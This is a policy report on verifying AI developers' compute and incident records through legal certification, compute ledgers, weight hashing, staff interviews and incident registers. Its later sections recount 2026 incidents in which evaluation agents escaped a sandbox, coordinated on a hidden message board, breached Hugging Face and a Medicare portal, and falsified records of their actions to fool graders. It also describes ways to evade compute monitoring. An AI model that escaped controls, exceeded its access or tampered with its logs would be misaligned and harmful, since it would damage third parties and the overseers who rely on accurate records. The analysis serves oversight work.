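Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The act protects employees who report fraud and tries to stop executives from pleading ignorance of their company's accounts. Section 302 requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to sign a certification in every quarterly and annual report. Each confirms that they have read the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no materially false statement. They also take responsibility for internal controls, the procedures meant to keep the accounts accurate, and confirm that they have told the auditors about any fraud by staff with a significant role in those controls.

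Section 906 requires a further certification. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the act was wilful.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests these sections as a model for AI companies, but he would also collect signed statements from several employees. He expects such statements to be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. An executive might have to certify every quarter that the company's compute records are unaltered and include every job above a given size. Before signing, a cautious executive would ask each team leader to confirm their part in writing. A leader who refused would alert the executive to a problem, and the executive could no longer claim that nobody had mentioned it.

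Evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley reduced misreporting is mixed. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies manipulated accounting estimates less after 2002. But they more often managed their profits by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research spending to meet a target, so their accounts could be accurate and still mislead. The act may also not have caused all of the drop in manipulated estimates, because Enron's collapse had frightened executives and auditors at about the same time.

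Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, made a cleaner comparison, using a size threshold in the rule. Section 404 requires managers to assess their internal controls every year, but companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares could delay compliance. Compared with companies that could delay, those that had to comply reported more cautious earnings, but the costs lowered the market value of small firms. Neither study isolates the effect of the executives' signatures, so the case for certification at AI companies rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

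Critics object that certification produces paperwork and scapegoats. Each signer relies on a form signed by somebody below, so forms can multiply without anybody checking the underlying records. When a statement turns out to be false, the person with the most incriminating signature may not be the one who gave the order. At the hospital company HealthSouth, five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to charges over an accounting fraud. The charges against the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, also covered his certifications, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. Prosecutors had to prove what he knew, though jurors may have had other reasons for acquitting him.

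An AI rule could reduce both problems. It could require the executive who controls the chip budget to sign, so the company can't delegate the risk to a data centre manager. It could also let the signer list known gaps in the records without penalty. Otherwise an honest executive with imperfect records would have to refuse to sign or lie.

### Which laws punish a false record

Sarbanes-Oxley also created an offence that doesn't require a signature. Under 18 U.S.C. 1519 (text available from GovInfo), anyone who knowingly alters, destroys, conceals or falsifies a record to obstruct or influence a federal investigation, or the proper handling of another federal matter, faces up to 20 years in prison. The investigation need not have started, because the offence includes acts in anticipation of one. The law applies to engineers as well as executives, and to private companies as well as listed ones.

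This offence covers only federal matters, which is its main gap for AI rules. An employee who altered a training log purely to deceive California's attorney general about SB 53 would probably not commit it. If Congress had a federal agency enforce similar duties, the same edit could lead to a long prison sentence. State law fills part of this gap. In New York, falsifying a business record with intent to defraud is a misdemeanour, and it becomes a felony if the person also meant to commit or conceal another crime. The RAISE Act imposes civil penalties, so hiding a breach would probably remain a misdemeanour.

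Prosecutors seem to use the federal offence rarely. TRAC's *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy* counted 12 prosecutions in fiscal 2025, though the figure may cover only half the year. The Ninth Circuit's *Obstruction of Justice*, a model jury instruction, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted knowingly. External commitments would help, since they can prove that a log changed and narrow down when. Access records may show which account made the change, and a colleague may know why it was made.

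The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, best known for banning bribes to foreign officials, also requires companies that file reports with the SEC to keep books that reflect their transactions and assets accurately and in reasonable detail. This books-and-records rule applies even where nobody paid a bribe. A company covered by the rule would probably break it by recording the cost of a secret training run as customer service. A false entry about what the chips were computing might not break the rule if it had no effect on the accounts.

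| Rule | Private AI company | Listed AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley certification (sections 302 and 906) | No | Yes, for financial reports |
| Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, books and records | No | Yes, for transactions and assets |
| Falsifying records in a federal matter (18 U.S.C. 1519) | Yes | Yes |
| Falsifying business records (New York) | Yes, if New York has jurisdiction | Yes, if New York has jurisdiction |

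"Private" here means a company that does not have to file reports with the SEC. Alphabet (which owns Google) and Meta are publicly listed. Any developer that sells shares to the public takes on the duties in the first two rows, but listing would not by itself require it to certify a compute log.

### When failing to keep a record is the offence

A manager can keep an incident out of the record without falsifying anything by telling her team to discuss it by phone. Financial regulators have dealt with similar behaviour by punishing firms for failing to keep records. Brokers and investment advisers must preserve many of their business messages, but staff at many firms were using WhatsApp and other apps that their employers did not archive. According to Finance Magnates, the regulators' campaign against this began with a $200 million fine for JPMorgan in December 2021.

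The following September, 16 firms admitted to the SEC (2022) that they had failed to preserve messages and agreed to pay the agency more than $1.1 billion. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, imposed another $710 million (Shearman & Sterling, *SEC And CFTC Orders Concerning Electronic Communications*). In August 2024, another 26 firms agreed to pay about $392 million. Three of them had reported themselves and would pay reduced penalties (SEC, *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined*, 2024).

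The SEC brought 95 such actions from fiscal 2022 onwards and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties, or about $24 million per action. It had to show that messages were missing, but not what they contained, so firms couldn't escape punishment by leaving no record of their conversations.

The SEC's present leadership regards the campaign as a mistake. In its annual enforcement results, the SEC (2026) calls the cases a "misallocation of Commission resources" and says they identified no direct harm to investors. Commissioner Mark Uyeda told investment advisers that the agency would no longer prioritise cases about messaging alone (Nicodemus, 2026). The SEC's July agenda included reform of the record-keeping rules (Mondaq's *SEC Watch*, 2026). *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (Corso, 2026) reported on 30 November that the agency had told the White House it could soon propose lighter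 duties for advisers.

The existing rules still apply, and FINRA has not followed the SEC's change of focus, according to *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* (Sullivan, 2026). Patterson Belknap notes that changes in SEC leadership could bring back more aggressive enforcement, and the time limits for bringing cases might let a later SEC pursue gaps that firms are leaving now.

The SEC is right that many of the missing messages may have been harmless, and $24 million is a large fine for harmless messages. But investigators can hardly identify harm in messages that nobody kept, which weakens the SEC's argument about harm. The fines also seem to have changed behaviour. The Law360 commentary *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* credits them with strengthening firms' efforts to keep records.

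An AI rule could avoid much of this dispute by exempting casual messages and penalising gaps only in records that software should make automatically. If thousands of chips ran for a week and the log contains no job for them, the company should have to explain the gap, even if nobody can show that the missing job was dangerous.

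## Keeping compute records that can be checked

An inspector who doesn't know how many chips a company has, and how much work they could have done, won't notice that thousands of them ran for a week without a job in the log. Compute is easier to track than most other AI inputs. Baker and colleagues point out that data and algorithms take up very little physical space, and that electricity has many other uses. High-end AI chips fill large buildings and do fairly specialised work, so an inspector can account for them without examining much unrelated business.

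### What each entry contains

A compute ledger needs an eight-field entry for every job. Different systems should supply the fields, so that one person can't easily falsify a whole entry.

| Field | Source of the value | Who might notice a false value |
|---|---|---|
| Job number | Scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to chips) | The engineer who started the job |
| Chips, by serial number | Scheduler, matched to the hardware inventory | Data centre technicians |
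| Start and end | Scheduler, using a synchronised clock | Operations staff on duty |
| Project | The engineer's choice from the finance department's list of approved projects | The project's leader and finance staff |
| Responsible person | Login system | The person named |
| Purpose | The responsible person's choice from a fixed list | Colleagues on the project |
| Model lineage: weights loaded and saved | Storage system, which hashes each weights file | Researchers who worked on either model |
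| Estimated FLOP | Accounting software, using the chips, hours and measured speed | Engineers who tune the training code |

Software can fill in six of these fields. Engineers enter the project and the purpose themselves, so those two are the easiest to falsify.

The lineage field would have exposed the split training run, because the accounting software could have linked the two jobs through the weights file they shared and added up their compute. Renaming the file wouldn't have hidden the link, since the hash would have stayed the same. Altering the weights slightly would change the hash, but the job that altered them should also have a ledger entry, unless somebody ran it on a machine the ledger doesn't cover.

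### Two ways to estimate a run's compute

If the company knows which chips a job used and for how long, it can estimate the compute from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and Baker and colleagues describe utilisation of about 50% as common in training.

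An auditor who uses the wrong peak speed for a chip will be off by a factor of two. Nvidia's H100, an older chip that many published estimates use, can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zero. Training runs can seldom use this shortcut. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic also doubles the peak, so the ledger should state which format a job used.

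At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s do about 4 × 10^19 operations per second in total, so they reach 10^26 FLOP in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. That is 70 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour).

The other method starts from the model's design:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text that the model learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or roughly 10^26 FLOP.

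The rule holds for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those the auditor should count only the parameters in use. The rule also misses much of the compute used in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many trial answers and learns from the ones that score well. California's threshold counts that compute, so a company that applied the rule only to its original training text could report a total that is too low.

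Comparing the two estimates can reveal a false declaration. Suppose a company declares a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the model's size and training data, but the ledger records 70 million chip-hours for the run. Utilisation would have been only 20%. Either the code was inefficient, or the chips did other work during those hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector assume efficient code. At 50% utilisation, the declared run needs only 28 million chip-hours, so the company has to explain the other 42 million.

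This assumption can make an honest company with inefficient code look suspicious. Baker and colleagues propose helping such companies reach the assumed efficiency, possibly with compensation. Assuming lower efficiency would avoid the false alarm, but a company with efficient code could then hide a second run in the hours it booked for the first.

### Reconciling the ledger with the hardware

Reconciliation means comparing one record with another produced by somebody else. Over 90 days, a cluster of 100,000 chips has 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours available. If the jobs in the ledger add up to 145 million, the ledger leaves 71 million unaccounted for. On H100s at 40% utilisation, those chip-hours would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

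The gap doesn't prove that such a run happened. Chips break down, wait for work or sit in boxes, and companies often log customer requests in a different system from training jobs. An honest company might account for the missing hours like this:

| Explanation | Chip-hours (millions) | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 chips arrived halfway through the period | 16 | Delivery and installation records |
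| 5% of capacity was under repair | 11 | Repair tickets and warranty claims |
| Chips served customers, and another system logged the work | 30 | Customer request logs and bills |
| Chips were idle | 14 | Electricity meters |

Electricity records are useful for checking claims that chips were idle. An H100 draws up to 700 watts when busy and perhaps a tenth of that when idle. If the company's chips were idle for all 71 million missing chip-hours, they should have used around 5 gigawatt-hours. A hidden training run could have used up to 50. A site-wide meter also counts cooling and other equipment, so meters on individual servers are more precise but cost more.

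A high power reading shows that the chips were busy, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling.

Small gaps matter if they recur. In the example, the 14 million idle chip-hours would be enough for only 2 × 10^25 FLOP. But a company could pause a hidden run and resume it the next quarter, and after five quarters with the same gap the run would reach 10^26 FLOP. A regulator should therefore carry unexplained hours forward instead of starting from zero each quarter.

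Reconciliation also gets harder as clusters grow. In a cluster ten times as large, 71 million chip-hours are only 3.3% of capacity, less than the share under repair in the example. Faster chips make the problem worse because each missing hour represents more computation. Baker and colleagues accept that outside measurements of this kind suit rules under which a small amount of undeclared compute does little harm.

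### Records that the company doesn't control

One manager might control both the ledger and the hardware inventory, so the best records to check them against come from other organisations, such as the chip seller, the cloud provider and the electricity supplier.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe an audit in which an auditor traces a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse receipts to the building where they should be. The method is cheap and unobtrusive, but Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents or hide behind complicated ownership structures.

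Visiting the data centre to check serial numbers is more effective, but inspectors can still be deceived. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers after the real ones had left the country. They advise inspectors to check that the equipment works. US export rules already require some foreign data centres with a special approved status to keep chip inventories and report twice a year, so requiring AI developers to keep an inventory would not be entirely new.

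Purchase records don't cover compute that a company rents. To track rented compute, the regulator needs the cloud provider's invoices and its record of which customer had which chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing the capacity that cloud providers supply, a check that export officials don't yet use. A company could spread its rentals over several providers or pay through a subsidiary, so the regulator would have to combine the invoices for the whole corporate group.

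These comparisons catch different bookkeeping failures:

- **Mislabelled jobs.** An engineer logs training as testing or customer service. The chip-hours still add up, so reconciliation finds nothing wrong. The lineage field may reveal the error, because testing a model or serving customers doesn't normally produce new weights.
- **One run booked as several.** The total is again correct, but each job appears to be below the legal threshold. Adding up all the jobs in a model's lineage gives the true figure.
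- **Compute rented elsewhere.** The job never enters the company's own scheduler, and its own chips show no gap. Invoices and the cloud provider's records are the best evidence.

All three can happen by accident. A research team may rent chips in a hurry and forget to tell whoever keeps the ledger. The penalty should therefore depend on whether the company corrected the ledger once it learned of the error.

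### Checking a run against its saved weights

Even a ledger that matches every invoice could misdescribe what a job did. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check a declared training run from evidence stored while it was under way. His design, which influenced much of the later work on verifying AI training, has four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and stores a hash of the copy.
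2. The company keeps a transcript of the training run, with the data, the settings and weights saved along the way.
3. Inspectors take a random sample of chips, read the stored hashes and check for tampering.
4. For each hash, the company has to produce a transcript that would have led to those weights. The inspectors test whether it is genuine without repeating the whole run.

The weights depend on everything that happened during training, so it should be very hard to invent a different history that produces the same weights. If the transcript is genuine, inspectors can use it to calculate the compute and learn what data the company used. Shavit's proposal would keep the data and weights themselves confidential during the check.

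Large runs use so many chips that inspectors need to examine only a few. For a company with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within 30 days of its end. He assumes each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average. Catching a run the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would take 24,300 inspections a year.

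Shavit presented the design as a list of problems to solve. Many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and chip software could not reliably tell training from other heavy computing. Repeating a training run doesn't give exactly the same weights, so inspectors have to accept small differences, which a cheater might exploit.

Later proposals put more monitoring outside the chips, partly because researchers have repeatedly broken the security features inside them. Baker and colleagues propose combining power sensors with devices that record samples of the data passing between chips, and rerunning random segments of the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and time-stamping all traffic in and out of a data centre, so the company can later show that its declared jobs match the traffic. Kimpson (2026),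 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, detected undeclared training on a single chip from the current it drew, but the method depended on an honest recording of the permitted work.

Baker and colleagues expect that companies will be able to get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. But a regulator could adopt part of Shavit's idea without new hardware, by requiring companies to keep the transcript of every large run and to deposit hashes of the saved weights with an outsider as training proceeds. To lie about a run later, a company would need a false history that matched all of those hashes.

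### Asking the staff who ran the jobs

A company that falsifies its ledger could also be exposed by employees who know it is false. Baker and colleagues list the people who ordered, carried out or supported an undeclared run, and the staff of any legitimate project that the company altered to hide it. If the company also had to defeat monitoring hardware, it might need specialists from a small field. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students.

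Baker and colleagues design their whistleblower programme for international agreements, where a government might watch employees' screens or block their messages. Companies would have to send relevant staff regularly to a nearby office that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that employers couldn't tell who had reported something.

During the visit, an employee would privately check the company's declarations on a computer whose screen neither the company's representative nor the inspectors can see. The inspectors would take only a hash from the computer, to check whether the company showed her the same declaration it gave them. The two sides would agree beforehand on what employees may disclose, so that reporting a false entry doesn't become a way to obtain trade secrets.

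The company might leave important witnesses off the list or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with research publications and social media, and ask visitors questions that anyone in their job should be able to answer. The people the company sent could also report the deception.

Interviews are meant to catch people who don't intend to reveal anything. An inspector might separately ask five engineers which weights a particular training job started from. If they had agreed to lie, their answers would have to match on every detail the inspector asked about. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher also lists lie detectors as an option, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better ones, because governments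 could abuse them.

These methods need little new technology, so regulators could introduce them quickly. But they rely on witnesses, so a company can weaken them by choosing loyal staff and telling each employee little.

Compulsory office visits would probably be excessive for a domestic regulator, since an employee in California can usually contact the attorney general from home. Checking declarations privately would still be useful.

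### Records on request, resident auditors and signed statements

Scher compares several ways for inspectors to get information from AI companies under an international ban on certain research. The most intrusive is to place full-time auditors inside the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

A lighter option is for the company to keep an auditable record of important activities, including compute jobs, code changes and meeting notes, and give inspectors the parts they ask for. Scher expects this to be easier to introduce than resident auditors and more acceptable to companies, but to provide weaker evidence. Inspectors have to know what to ask for, while a resident auditor might overhear engineers discussing a job that isn't in the records.

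Inspectors can narrow the gap by comparing the records with things the company can't hide. Scher suggests product releases. If a company launches a model and the records contain no training run large enough to have produced it, the inspector can ask about the discrepancy.

Some companies are building central records for their own reasons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 January 2027 for "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical AI development activities. The company plans to have AI search these records for security threats and for misconduct by employees or AI systems. The goal doesn't include showing the records to a regulator, but Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to internal information. If that access extended to the central records, the evaluators could do some of the work of Scher's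 resident auditors.

Scher proposes that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements confirming that no forbidden research is under way or planned. For a compute ledger, the signers might come from infrastructure, finance, purchasing, security and research. The finance officer would see the cloud invoices, for example, and the researcher would know which models the company had trained.

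A false statement is riskier when five people must sign it instead of one, but a company that chooses the signers can pick people who know nothing about the facts. A regulator could instead choose them at random from everyone with access to the cluster, and let each sign only for what they had seen. A purchasing manager can honestly confirm how many chips arrived, but her signature would be weak evidence of a training run's purpose.

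### Small experiments and hidden purposes

A ledger works best for very large runs, but much AI research needs far less compute. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, which found that about half needed no more computing capacity than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. At 40% utilisation, 10^21 FLOP takes about 700 chip-hours. Reconciling the records of a cluster that offers 216 million chip-hours over 90 days would not reveal use that small.

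A rule against small experiments would therefore need other evidence, such as code reviews or reports from staff. The ledger would still help somewhat, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large models. Scher notes that researchers have to test promising ideas at a larger scale, where their work becomes easier to detect.

Recording a job's purpose accurately is harder still. Shavit observes that training a model for a socially useful purpose takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in code and data. A company might record a job's chips, hours and lineage correctly, label it safety research, and then use the results to make its next model more capable. The job may have served both purposes. An inspector could read the code and the training data, but might still need a researcher on the project to explain what the company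 wanted the results for.

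## Keeping incident records that can be checked

Scheduling software can record jobs in the compute ledger automatically. Incidents are harder to record this way because someone has to decide whether an event was an incident, how serious it was and whether the law requires a report.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, and most of the agents ran on a research model it never meant to release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR employees and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they had improvised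 inside OpenAI's systems. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI's own technical report on the incident gives these dates:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking evaluation and find a message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
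| 5 July | After an internal software service fails, responders find that agents had taken control of it. They open a security incident and take the service offline |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach, without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
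| 19 July | Another alert leads responders to start shutting down the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its own agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. But by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know on 5 and 6 July that the message board existed or why it mattered. Some of their responders had known about it for more than a week, and another team had seen one in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

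### From the first alert to the closed file

Handling an incident takes eight steps. Somebody can suppress or delay the record at each of them, but will usually leave a trace.

| Step | Who could suppress or delay the record | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | An engineer who mutes an alert, or a manager who leaves a system unmonitored | The changed alert settings, and raw logs of activity that raised no alert |
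| Preserve | An engineer who rebuilds a machine before copying its logs | The rebuild command, and a gap in the logs |
| Open an entry | A responder who deals with the alert informally, or a manager who tells her to | An alert with no matching entry |
| Classify | A manager or committee that chooses too low a severity | The earlier classification, and any written dissent |
| Start the legal clock | Lawyers who choose a late date of discovery | Earlier alerts, messages and meeting invitations |
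| Notify | An executive who holds back the report | Dated drafts, and the recipient's receipt |
| Investigate | Leaders who restrict the dates, the questions or the data | The investigation's written terms, and a list of refused requests |
| Close | A manager who accepts a vague cause to protect her team | Unfinished repairs, or the same fault under a new entry number |

These traces help only if somebody looks for them. The simplest check is to number every alert and require an entry for each one, even if the entry just explains why the alert was harmless. If the monitoring tools raised 412 alerts in June and the register has 409 entries, an auditor can ask about the other three. Depositing a fingerprint of the register with an outsider every day also stops the company from backdating a missing entry.

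Preserving evidence often conflicts with the urge to repair the damage. On 5 July OpenAI kept a copy of the compromised service's storage before rebuilding it. Two weeks later, responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files they had preserved from an outside account the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after its own breach, and that the same outside account appeared in its investigation. OpenAI could make this connection because it had kept the files and could compare them with Hugging Face's records.

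Classification failed on 27 June, when the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has since changed the default so that the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor can check this rule from two time stamps, without judging how dangerous the activity was. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate already knowing what the monitoring had to find.

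### What an entry should contain

Comparing OpenAI's report with a full set of incident register fields shows how much a public account can leave out, although the report was not meant to be a register.

| Field | What the company should record | What OpenAI's report gives for the 27 June alert |
|---|---|---|
| Number and links | A consecutive number, and related earlier alerts | No number, but a similar message board seen in May |
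| Time of the event | Start and end, estimated if necessary | Agents took control of the service on 26 June |
| Time of discovery | When the alert fired, and when a person first read it | The date only |
| Who knew | Each person told, and when | On-call responders, without names or times |
| Classification and reasons | The severity, which legal definitions apply and why, and who disagreed | Nothing |
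| Decisions | What staff did or chose not to do, and who decided | On-call staff advised against stopping the run |
| Evidence | Where the logs are, and their hashes | Storage preserved on 5 July |
| Notifications | Which outsiders the company told, and when | The service's maker, on 6 July |
| Later changes | The old and new values, with author, time and reason | Nothing |
| Closure | The cause, the repairs and who approved them | Service rebuilt by 6 July |

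The list of who knew could backfire, since a manager can stay off it by not opening alerts. The register should therefore also name the person responsible for reading each alert, so that a manager who never opened one assigned to her still appears in the record.

California requires much less. According to the text of SB 53 at Counsel Stack, an incident report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. The report doesn't have to include the date of discovery, so the state can't tell from it whether the company met its 15-day deadline. Members of the public can also report incidents through the state's system. A company in Hugging Face's position could file a report, which might show that the developer knew about the incident earlier than it claimed.

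### What outsiders could check

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the agents' written reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data.

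METR first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI provided a second, overlapping set of 1,196, using the simpler rule of selecting runs that had used the main message board. METR then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other auditors could use this test whenever a company selects the evidence, if they have a second record to compare it with.

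The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them instead and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions. Such estimates are good enough to describe an attack over several days but may not be enough to prove that a company missed a 72-hour deadline.

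The agents had also falsified some of the evidence. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made the record of its actions misleading. All these cases were small, obvious tests, though METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, however, says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both accounts could be true if the logs accurately recorded false output and no agent altered them afterwards. Either way, a company can't assume that a transcript is accurate just because no employee has edited it. It needs a separate record of the same actions, made by a system the agents can't access.

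Most of the transcripts were so long that METR used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, to analyse them. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it could detect such lies.

The investigation's terms excluded the question of what OpenAI's staff knew, which matters most for enforcement. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the activity in May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and METR also agreed that METR would not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had investigated. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that it was still an open question what OpenAI knew and when.

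According to The Decoder, METR says a fuller independent investigation should trace the behaviour back to the model's training and test whether the planned countermeasures address the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish basic facts sooner. A regulator would also need the incident register and interviews with the staff who made the decisions.

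### When a company discovers an incident

A deadline for reporting an incident means little if the company can choose its own discovery date. The table shows three possible discovery dates for the events at OpenAI, assuming the law covered them. It also includes New York's 72-hour deadline for comparison, although that rule was not yet in force.

| What counts as discovery | Due in California (15 days) | Due under New York's rule (72 hours) |
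|---|---|---|
| The alert on 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
| The compromised service found on 5 July | 20 July | 8 July |
| The link to Hugging Face made on 20 July | 4 August | 23 July |

The first two rows cover what the agents had done inside OpenAI, because the attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened. A report on 30 June would have given the state 11 days to ask questions before the attack began. California's deadline for the same alert would have fallen in the middle of the attack.

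The sources differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. In OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert on 19 July started the investigation, and OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face. An incident register with reliable time stamps could show which account is correct.

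OpenAI had much of the evidence it needed to recognise the danger earlier. Agents openly discussed cheating in the transcripts, and the first post on a message board dates from 12 May. But the company had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding rather than on research and testing. After the attack, it searched millions of past runs and found that related misbehaviour had increased during the model's training.

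Anthropic's records seem to have gone unread for longer. On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic to check its logs, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. If Anthropic first recognised the April breach in July, a 15-day deadline would have started about three months after the breach, and Anthropic could easily have met it. A deadline that starts at discovery therefore does nothing to make a company read its logs.

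An OpenAI agent gained access to the Australian government's portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, in June 2026. OpenAI knew by August but did not tell the government until 10 September, at least ten days later and possibly more than five weeks. In the meantime, the government had no chance to protect the portal or check for itself what the agent had seen.

More such cases are probably recorded in old logs. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed escaped agents weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four organisations brought against five AI developers, cites reports that several companies were investigating dozens, and eventually thousands, of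 similar events. These are allegations, and many of the events may have been trivial. On 16 September OpenAI published a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain".

If a legal deadline ran from when a company should have known of an incident, companies might monitor less, because thorough monitoring produces more evidence of what they should have known. A safer rule would require them to monitor certain systems and review the results within a fixed time. For example, staff might have to read every serious alert within a day and a random sample of transcripts every week. The regulator could then penalise a missed review even if the unread logs contained nothing harmful.

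### Whether California's law required a report

State officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. At a 10 August legislative hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

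Three of the act's four headings almost certainly did not apply, because they require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The agents took credentials, code and some internal data from Hugging Face, and nobody has reported an injury.

The remaining heading, deception by a model against its developer, is harder to dismiss. It has several parts, and the answer to each is disputable:

- **Deception of the developer.** METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its transcripts were clearly interested in tampering with the record of their actions. But in the cases it examined, they wanted to fool the software that scored the test, and OpenAI saw little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers. A court would have to decide whether fooling a company's scoring software counts as deceiving the company.
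- **Getting round controls or monitoring.** The agents plainly got round OpenAI's controls. However, breaking through a barrier isn't necessarily deception, so the state would have to connect the two.
- **Outside a test meant to provoke the deception.** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the act as excluding this kind of evaluation. But the test was designed to provoke hacking of an assigned target, and its instructions told agents to use only a specified weakness. The act excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, so OpenAI would have a weak case on this point.
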